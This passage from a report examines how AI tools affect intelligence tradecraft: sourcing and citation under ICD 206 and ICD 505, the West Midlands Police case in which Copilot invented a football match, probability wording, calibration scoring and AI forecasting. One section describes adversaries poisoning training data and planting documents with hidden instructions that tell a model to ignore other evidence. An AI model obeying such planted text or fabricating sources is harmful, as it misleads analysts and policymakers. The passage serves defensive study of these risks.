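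This is called circular reporting, and false corroboration misled people long before language models, as in the Curveball case. Software could help by comparing thousands of reports and flagging two that share the same odd detail or misspelled name, which a tired analyst might miss. But somebody has to set it that task, and it needs a record of where each report originated. Agencies hide this information to keep sources alive, so in many cases only an officer with access to the clerk's true identity could discover that the two sources are the same person.

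ICD 206 helps by instructing analysts to cite the most original source, which encourages them to trace the reporting back to the clerk. Its source summary statement is also the natural place to explain what counts as corroboration. But the statement is optional, so a draft could include two accurate endnotes, meet the compulsory requirements and still mislead its reader. The error could spread beyond the report. ODNI wants analysts' citations in a standard technical format partly so that collectors can see how often their reporting gets used, and here the clerk would look like two productive sources.

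AI-written reports could also create a new kind of circular reporting. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo went out in the standard format. If a report like that stays in a database, another system could retrieve it months later and treat it as new support for the same claim. No public account shows that this has happened, but little about a report in the standard format would lead the second system to exclude it.

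### How often do citations fail?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) is the largest public test of AI sourcing, and it used questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31 percent of answers had serious ones, such as missing references or references that did not support the claim. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent, including some of the same answers.

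Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25 percent. An agency therefore cannot learn much about its own tool from the average across assistants.

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested a narrower task, similar to following the rule about original sources. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. They often cited a republished copy instead of the original, which in intelligence work would make one report look like several.

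Neither test checked sentence by sentence whether a real source supported the claim it was cited for. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. They split models' answers into statements and used another model, whose verdicts they had checked against doctors', to compare each statement with the cited page. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support in the source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

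These percentages are not reliable estimates for a classified system in late 2026, because developers have since replaced the models and the broadcasters tested free consumer products on the open web. An agency can restrict its system to a fixed collection of numbered reports. A simple program can then reject any endnote whose number is not in the collection, which would remove most invented references.

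Some real references would still fail to support the sentences that cite them, and this problem may be worse with secret material than with news. Intelligence reports are fragmentary and full of deliberately vague descriptions of people. A journalist can check a chatbot's answer about an election against a dozen public accounts, but an agency may have only one report on a shipment, and most readers lack permission to open it. The types of failure found with news probably also occur with intelligence reports, but the rates could be higher or lower, so an agency would have to measure them on its own documents.

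### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, a British intelligence assessment did include something an AI tool had made up. This was police intelligence about public order at a football match, not the work of a national intelligence agency, and neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 applied. The case is useful because inspectors and members of Parliament have published far more about it than anyone has about the Chinese ship.

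Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. West Midlands Police wanted to keep Maccabi's supporters away, largely because of disorder when the club had played in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on event safety, recommended giving Maccabi's supporters no tickets. After strong public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing for another discussion on 24 October.

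That written report described Maccabi's most recent match in Britain, against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which Cooke then led. One interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

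The imaginary match did not cause the original ban, since the group had made its decision eight days earlier. AI may still have had some influence on that decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, relies on confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. A letter that a police commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October contained some questionable AI-derived material. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, but thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds.

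The assessment had other problems besides Copilot. The written report listed 5,000 police officers on duty in Amsterdam, but the force's own notes of a conversation with Dutch commanders gave about 2,000. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the higher number a "professional assumption". The officer who had spoken to the Dutch threw away his handwritten notes. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted their existing view of the Maccabi supporters.

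The force had a process that might have caught the errors, but according to Cooke, some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. A rule like ICD 206 could have helped with the West Ham match in particular, because anyone trying to cite the most original source in an endnote would have looked for a match report or a result and found nothing.

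Tracing the claim took more than two months. Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but found that others in the force knew by his second appearance. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, so checking an official list of approved tools would not have revealed the source.

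The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, is still investigating Guildford and four other people (IOPC, 2026). One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks on any AI-assisted intelligence product, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and have people verify what it produces.

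### Material planted for machines to find

Nobody planted the false claim about the West Ham match, but an adversary could plant one like it. Intelligence services have long fed each other false documents. When an agency uses AI to select what its analysts read, an adversary can write those documents to mislead the AI as well.

Adversaries could try to influence a model's training by publishing large amounts of false text in the hope that developers collect it. They could instead place a document where a search program is likely to find it. A document may also contain hidden instructions to the model, such as to ignore other evidence, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. If a system retrieves a false document, there is at least an endnote that someone can investigate, but there is no source to cite for false text the model absorbed in training.

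Researchers disagree about how well mass publication works as a way to get false claims into chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, and found that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and found false claims in only 5 percent of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 percent. They argue that chatbots use such sites mainly when better sources have published little on a subject. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

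Even on the less alarming view, this is a problem for intelligence agencies, because they often ask about obscure companies, ports and officials on which little reliable material exists. An adversary can create circular reporting by putting the same false claim on twenty websites, and a system that counts agreement will treat the claim as well supported. ICD 206 lists "possible denial and deception" among the things a source descriptor may cover, so analysts already have a reason to ask who gains from a document. But someone still has to investigate the websites, which takes much longer than creating them.

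### What ICD 505 adds

The intelligence community's AI directive, ICD 505, covers sourcing in three short clauses. Its published text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to maintain the traceability of data between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". It also requires them to design and deploy AI, "when relevant", so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. A drafting tool that cannot link a sentence to a numbered report would probably have trouble meeting that requirement.

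The third clause requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive. NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" template does this for products without human authors, but work that combines human and AI contributions is harder to label. If an analyst writes every word of a report but a classifier chose which 50 messages out of a million the analyst read, the classifier has arguably influenced the report more than a chatbot would by tidying its grammar. ODNI does not define "substantially", so two agencies could label the same work differently.

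Each of these clauses leaves room for exceptions. An agency can leave off the label when operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Some of these reasons are sound, since a label could reveal that the United States can process a certain type of signal. But this clause does not require the agency to tell an overseer that it has withheld a label, so an outsider could not easily find out how often the exception was used. "Practicable" is also flexible, because a model that answers from its training can never trace every statement to a document, and an agency might decide that partial tracing is enough.

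The directive also mostly exempts AI that is free to the public, provided that the agency has not modified it, uses it on the same terms as the public and follows other laws and policies. Such tools remain subject to the community's AI risk framework but not to the directive's labelling and traceability clauses. An American analyst who looked up a football match in a free chatbot could pass on the answer without an ICD 505 label, though the ordinary sourcing rules would still apply if the answer went into a product that ICD 206 covers.

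### Recording the prompt and the model

In December 2024, ODNI issued a citation standard for public and commercial information, ICS 206-01, that goes further than a label. Federal News Network reports that it covers both generative AI and classification models. According to an unofficial summary by Pangea Research, the citation should let a reader judge what the tool contributed, since the same model can give different results with a different version, prompt or threshold.

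The standard's example of a citation for generative AI includes the whole prompt. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for a company that sells open-source intelligence software, reproduces the example. In it, an imaginary analyst asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing and tells the model to "include citations from National Geographic". The prompt is worth recording because it shows what the analyst wanted, but someone must still look up the articles the model cites to check that they exist and support the text.

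ICS 206-01 is about open sources, so it does not obviously cover a model that drafts from intercepted emails. The proposal in The Cipher Brief to record the data, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model would close that gap if ODNI applied it to all analytic products. Prompts can expose a bias that endnotes would not. "What is this ship carrying?" and "Explain why this cargo is suitable for a nuclear programme" might produce drafts that cite the same manifest but reach different conclusions. The choice of model can also hide bias, because an analyst might run four models and keep only the answer that suited the boss. A useful record would therefore include the three discarded answers.

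A record of the prompt alone would not let an investigator repeat the work. Models usually choose among probable words at random, vendors update them, and the document store changes every day. The agency would also need to keep the model's version, any standing instructions, the passages the model retrieved and its unedited output. This is a lot of sensitive material to store, and analysts may experiment less if they expect an inspector to read every failed prompt.

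Under ICD 206, when analysts cite something that their agency does not routinely store, such as "a chat session transcript", the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI wrote this before chatbots were common, but the words also fit a conversation with one. For products with a stated time horizon, such as National Intelligence Estimates, the agency keeps the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. For other products, a year may be too short, because reviews can come later than that. The Senate committee published its findings on the Iraq estimate almost two years after the estimate came out.

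## Does "likely" mean the same thing when an AI system writes it?

An endnote can lead a reader to the evidence, but a policymaker also needs to know how probable the conclusion is. US analysts express this with a short list of approved words, such as "likely" and "very likely". A language model uses the same words fluently because they are common in its training text, but the events it calls likely may not happen as often as the word implies. An agency can find out only by recording the model's judgments and comparing them with what happens.

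### The approved words

In ICD 203, ODNI sets out two rows of terms for likelihood and gives each pair a range of percentages.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
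| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets. A product that does mix them must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Some of the ranges are wide. An analyst can write "likely" for odds of about 5 to 4 or nearly 4 to 1, and the reader cannot tell which the analyst meant.

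Likelihood differs from analytic confidence, which depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgment and on how well the analyst understands the subject. People can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, because they know how coins behave. In the invented centrifuge case, an analyst who has only the port clerk's story might also put the chance of enrichment at 50 percent, but with low confidence, because one more document could move that figure to 10 or 90.

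ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have moderate confidence that the equipment is likely for enrichment" breaks this rule, and a reader might wonder whether "moderate" lowers the odds. A better draft would say that the equipment is likely for enrichment, then explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the case depends on the translation of one word. Software can easily catch sentences that break the rule, but checking whether the evidence justifies "low" is much harder.

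### A "serious possibility"

The idea of tying words to odds goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. That March, US officials wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

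Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to prevent this. They first tried 11 phrases, decided the distinctions were too fine, and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never wanted analysts to attach an adjective to it.

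Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. He admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words.

Later evidence partly supports the poets. In an early CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed about "likely" and "probable" but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy offices consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts did, so a policymaker may discount a warning that the analyst thought was clear. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, similarly reports that people in a public quiz split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable.

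ODNI's scale leaves out the worst of these probability words. Readers also come closer to the intended meaning when the percentage appears beside the word than when they have to look it up in a table.

### How language models interpret the words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested how 19 language models, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models, interpret 11 expressions of probability. They asked each model ten times for the number from 0 to 100 that matched each expression, and compared the answers with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people.

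The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human average combines people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance with people who take it to mean about fifty-fifty.

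This could mislead readers when a model summarises other reports. If a source report calls a military use for the equipment "possible", the model might change that to "roughly even chance". That phrase is on ODNI's list, so it would look like an estimate somebody had made.

In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. The leading models were fairly consistent, but a few models did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made individual models more consistent but increased the differences between models. An agency that drafts with one model and summarises with another could therefore use "unlikely" with two different meanings in the same report.

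The researchers did not show the models ODNI's table of ranges, so the models were giving everyday meanings. An agency can put the table in its system's instructions, which would probably remove much of the disagreement but might not remove all of it. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher number to the same phrase when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, which people also do, but much less. Even a model that applied the table perfectly could be wrong about the probability itself.

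### Where a model's "likely" comes from

The likelihood in a machine-written draft could come from the probabilities the model assigns to words, a percentage it writes when asked, or a phrase it uses in a paragraph.

Suppose an analyst asks whether the equipment is for enrichment, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 as the next token. This is a prediction about text, and it can change with the wording of the question. Some of the remaining 0.2 may also belong to words like "Probably", which would lead to much the same answer. Token probabilities are still useful when a question has a short, definite answer. A review that Petridis and colleagues cite found them more reliable than the confidence models express in words.

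If the analyst asks for a percentage, the model generates "80 percent" the same way it generates any other text. It may first work through the evidence and the frequency of similar events, which can produce a very good estimate. But the analyst can't tell from the number alone whether it came from such reasoning or merely sounds right. In another experiment that Petridis and colleagues describe, models nearly always stated close to maximum confidence, whether their answers were right or wrong.

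The least trustworthy "likely" is one that a model writes when nobody asked it for a probability. Intelligence reports are full of such words, so a model imitating their style will use them even if its instructions didn't lead it to estimate anything. Human analysts sometimes hedge out of habit too, but a supervisor can ask them what odds they had in mind.

Training can change how well a model's probabilities, and its use of words like "likely", match reality. Training a model to predict text rewards it for assigning sensible probabilities to words, but later training on graders' preferences may not. If the graders like a confident tone, the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Developers could improve the match by also rewarding accurate probabilities at this stage. An agency therefore cannot assume that a new version of a model expresses uncertainty as reliably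 as the old one did.

Even an accurate probability would not measure the quality of the evidence. Engineers call a classifier's score its "confidence", which adds to the confusion. A classifier might label a shape as a missile launcher with a confidence of 0.92 even though the photograph is two years old and the launcher may have moved. An analyst who reported that score as "high confidence" would be misusing ODNI's term, which describes the quality of the evidence.

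### Scoring the words against events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One forecast reveals very little about the forecaster's calibration, since even a 10 percent event sometimes happens.

The Brier score is a standard measure of accuracy over many forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

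Suppose an AI system calls 40 judgments "very likely", and the agency scores them at 87.5 percent, the middle of that range. If 26 come true, each of those contributes (0.875 − 1)², or about 0.016, and each of the 14 failures contributes 0.875², or about 0.766. The average is about 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. Most of its judgments were right, but its stated confidence was far too high. It would have scored about 0.228 if it had said 65 percent, the rate at which the events happened, which falls in the range for "likely".

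If the 40 judgments were independent, bad luck would be unlikely to explain the result. With an 87.5 percent chance for each judgment, the probability that 26 or fewer would come true is less than 1 in 4,000. At 80 percent, the bottom of the range, it is about 1 in 50. However, 40 judgments about one war are not independent, because a single false assumption could make many of them wrong.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. If 26 of 40 judgments turn out to be true, a system that assigned 65 percent to all 40 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which 26 to believe. A system that assigned 95 percent to those 26 and 5 percent to the other 14 would have a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. Researchers call the ability to separate true judgments from false ones discrimination.

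### How accurate are human analysts?

The best public evidence on human analysts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Finished reports expressed probabilities only in words, but the analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the events had happened.

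The analysts did very well. They put 94 percent of the forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent, and their Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes broke this score into parts. They started with a figure for how varied the outcomes were, subtracted one for discrimination and added one for miscalibration:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The invented AI system gave every judgment the same probability, so its discrimination is zero and its sum would be 0.2275 − 0 + 0.0506, or about 0.278.

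The Canadians' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought probable happened more often than they had said, and events they thought improbable happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of this afterwards by making the forecasts more extreme, for example changing 75 percent to 90 percent. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The same adjustment would make an overconfident AI system's forecasts worse, and Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

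In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected that many of the forecasting questions had been easy. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half earned a nearly perfect score. They pointed out that it is easier to get a good Brier score for weather forecasts in Phoenix than in St. Louis. They also objected that the Brier score treats overpredicting and underpredicting an event as equally bad, even though missing World War III would be a serious failure for analysts who were right about everything else.

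A larger follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, weakens the first objection. The researchers extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could score 2,013. They again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. They found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good calibration.

A bigger limitation is that the scoring left out many judgments. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 but did not score the quarter that were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, or the 15 percent that were conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y is likely". About 16 percent of the remaining forecasts used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into numbers. Among the forecasts with numbers, about one in five had no clear outcome. A judgment about what a ship is carrying now is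 not a forecast, so the Canadian results provide little evidence of how often human analysts get that kind of question right.

### AI forecasters have caught up

AI systems now forecast public events nearly as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

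They caught up slightly sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute is comparing new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has an obvious interest, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

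ForecastBench also takes some questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site by August had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on those questions by staying close to the market price, but an agency asking about a secret shipment would not have one.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the outdated human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 questions about events such as company deliveries and stock-market listings. Metaculus combined each group's answers and compared the two teams, with zero meaning they did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*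 (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In the summer results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency cannot assume that the model it has bought forecasts as well as the best ones.

These competitions mostly test bots on simple questions about public events. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how far the bots' success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Policymakers often ask intelligence agencies such questions. For example, an official deciding whether American forces should board a Chinese ship would want to know how China would respond. Agencies also work with incomplete secret reports that an adversary may have planted, and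 no public competition reproduces those conditions.

The successful bots also take a precise question, search for evidence and produce a number, which an ordinary drafting tool may not do. An agency could make its drafting tool call such a forecaster before it writes "likely", and the results suggest that this would be worth trying. If the tool writes the word without calling one, the bots' record is no reason to trust it.

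### An early British proposal

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should explain AI's uncertainty to senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers consulted 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, through interviews and focus groups. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to election security using invented results from an AI classifier. The officials trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They were also more willing to rely on it when other kinds of intelligence supported its results. This seems sensible, provided the other intelligence does not come from the same original source.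 The exercise did not test whether any particular wording led officials to better decisions.

British analysts already use one scale for likelihood, the Probability Yardstick, and a separate rating for analytic confidence. Hughes and colleagues proposed adding standard terms for the limitations of AI and guidance on when a reader needs to know that AI contributed. The main text would stay free of technical detail, but officials could ask for information on the system's performance and get a short expert briefing before a high-stakes decision. The researchers also wanted a formal accreditation programme for AI systems.

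They left the evaluation of accuracy and error rates to the organisation that writes the assessment. That is reasonable, but analysts can pass on an error rate only if somebody has measured it. Hughes and colleagues also describe how a system's confidence scores could mislead analysts. A biased model can influence what an agency collects next and then assign higher confidence scores because the new data share its bias.

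The government publicised the study in *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, but there is little public information on which recommendations it adopted.

### What would an agency have to log?

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. ICD 203 does not require such tracking, because its mandatory product evaluations need not record whether the forecast events happened.

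To score an AI system, an agency would need to save each probability it gives as a number before anyone converts it into a word. The agency could still print "likely" in the report if it kept the original figure, such as 62 percent, in a log. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test how rounding affects accuracy. Replacing the numbers with broad categories, including those that intelligence analysts use, consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

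The forecasts in the log would also need to be worded so that somebody can later check them. "The equipment is for enrichment" could remain in dispute for years. "Inspectors or imagery will confirm the equipment at an enrichment site by 30 June" can be checked on that date, but it is a narrower claim, because the equipment could be for enrichment without anyone finding it by then. People who did not write the forecast should decide whether it came true. In the Canadian study, two coders who judged the same 50 forecasts agreed on 90 percent of them, so even careful scoring involves some error.

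If a person edits the draft, the agency should keep both the machine's probability and the final one. With only the final one, the agency could miss that an analyst had corrected a bad system's mistakes or made a good system's answers worse. Ideally, an analyst would also record a probability before seeing the machine's. The agency could then compare the two on the same questions, which avoids the problem of Phoenix and St. Louis. The log should also include discarded drafts, so that the score does not cover only the answers analysts liked.

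Analytic confidence needs its own entry, with the reasons for the level assigned. The Brier score does not measure it, but an agency could test whether the confidence labels are meaningful by checking whether low-confidence judgments change more than high-confidence ones when new evidence arrives.

Some outcomes will mislead even a careful scorer. If an agency warns that an attack is very likely and the government prevents it, the forecast will look wrong. Agencies also tend to learn the truth only in certain cases, such as when troops board a ship or inspectors enter a building. Officials choose those cases partly because of the intelligence, so the cases may not resemble the rest. The log should mark cases in which officials acted on the judgment, and scorers should examine them separately.

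Testing a new model on old cases is quick, but the model's training data may include what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as a reason to distrust several papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters. Cases that never became public are safer, if the agency has enough with known outcomes. Otherwise it has to wait for new forecasts to resolve. Many strategic forecasts take months, and a vendor may replace the model in the meantime, so analysts may have stopped using a system by the time the agency finishes scoring it.

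## Does AI widen or narrow the explanations analysts consider?

An analyst who doesn't consider that a hospital might have ordered a centrifuge will overestimate the chance that it is for enriching uranium, even if they word their estimate carefully. The fourth tradecraft standard in ICD 203 therefore calls for analysis of alternatives, which ODNI defines as "the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses" about events, near-term outcomes and possible futures.

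To meet the standard, analysts should assess each plausible alternative, not just mention it. They should consider such things as the assumptions behind it, its likelihood and what it would mean for the United States. They should also name indicators, meaning observations that would make the alternative more or less likely. This matters most when the evidence is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

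A machine-written paragraph on alternatives is useful only if it contains an explanation the analyst would otherwise have missed or dismissed too quickly.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

Agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for writing down their reasoning. One of the oldest is devil's advocacy. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a devil's advocate as someone who defends a minority view as strenuously as possible, whether or not they believe it. In the invented centrifuge case, a supervisor might ask a colleague to make the best case that the order came from a hospital.

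A red team reasons from the adversary's point of view. For example, it might plan how to import enrichment equipment unnoticed and realise that a hospital order would be good cover. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team*, a summary of Micah Zenko's book, distinguishes this from a "B team", a second group that develops a competing analysis from the policymaker's own point of view.

American intelligence officials have argued for decades about formal ways to challenge a consensus. On 4 October 1973 they judged that a major Arab-Israeli war was unlikely, and one began two days later. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, then wanted to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into the analytic process. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), Colby's staff spent about a year on a proposal,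 but most of the managers they interviewed opposed a formal system. Some thought playing devil's advocate would push people into increasingly extreme positions, because everyone would know they were acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that nobody had grounds to believe. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

Richard Shryock, whose staff wrote it, thought a good challenger needed a different perspective more than deep knowledge. He thought the challenger should not share the analysts' preconceptions or read "every scrap of current intelligence". An AI system that works from the same reports as the analyst, and perhaps from the analyst's own draft, doesn't obviously fit that description.

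### Three explanations and four pieces of evidence

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a more elaborate technique that Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts first list the possible explanations, preferably in a group with varied backgrounds. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't. They use a matrix to judge each piece of evidence against every explanation, and remove evidence that doesn't help them choose between explanations. They rank the explanations by trying to disprove them, and check whether the result depends on a few doubtful items. Finally, they report the likelihood of all the explanations and name future events that would show their conclusion was wrong.

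Here is a small matrix for the centrifuge case, with some invented evidence added.

| Evidence | Enrichment | Hospital laboratories | Resale abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email uses a word that covers both kinds of centrifuge | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The buyer paid through a foreign intermediary | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The cargo list includes tubes for blood samples | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
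| Lorries took the crates to a hospital depot inland | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows fit every explanation, so they do not help an analyst choose between them. If the country is under sanctions, for example, hospitals and traders may also pay through intermediaries. An analyst who suspects enrichment could still write a persuasive paragraph about the suspicious word and the roundabout payment. Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Evidence that does help to choose is called diagnostic.

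Suppose the analyst starts with a 25 percent chance of enrichment, 50 percent for hospitals and 25 percent for resale, and thinks the ambiguous word had a 90 percent chance of appearing in the email under each explanation. Multiplying each starting probability by 0.9 gives 0.225, 0.45 and 0.225. Dividing these products by their total, 0.9, gives 25, 50 and 25 percent again.

Unlike the items in the first two rows, the blood-sample tubes change the probabilities. If they had a 10 percent chance of being on the cargo list under enrichment and a 60 percent chance under each of the other two explanations, the products are 0.025, 0.30 and 0.15. Dividing by their total of 0.475 gives about 5 percent for enrichment, 63 percent for hospitals and 32 percent for resale. Twenty more items like those in the first two rows would not change these figures, but they would make a draft about enrichment look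 much better supported.

The 10 percent figure is itself a judgment. A government hiding an enrichment programme might pack blood-sample tubes to mislead analysts, and Heuer warns analysts not to rule out deception merely because they see no sign of it.

### Does the matrix improve human judgment?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it, and let the others work however they liked.

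Everyone had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The task gave each tribe's share of the population and the probabilities for 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, so the researchers could calculate how likely each tribe was. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent. Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 percent) chose it, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 percent).

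ACH did change how analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with eight of the 25 untrained analysts. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts, and ACH gives no guidance on using such figures. Nine trained analysts also reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. None of the 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached a conclusion that conflicted with that reasoning.

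The groups were so small that ACH could have raised or lowered the success rate by more than 20 percentage points without the experiment clearly showing it. The researchers also supplied all four hypotheses, so they did not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they had missed. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. Their argument is convincing for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of explanations.

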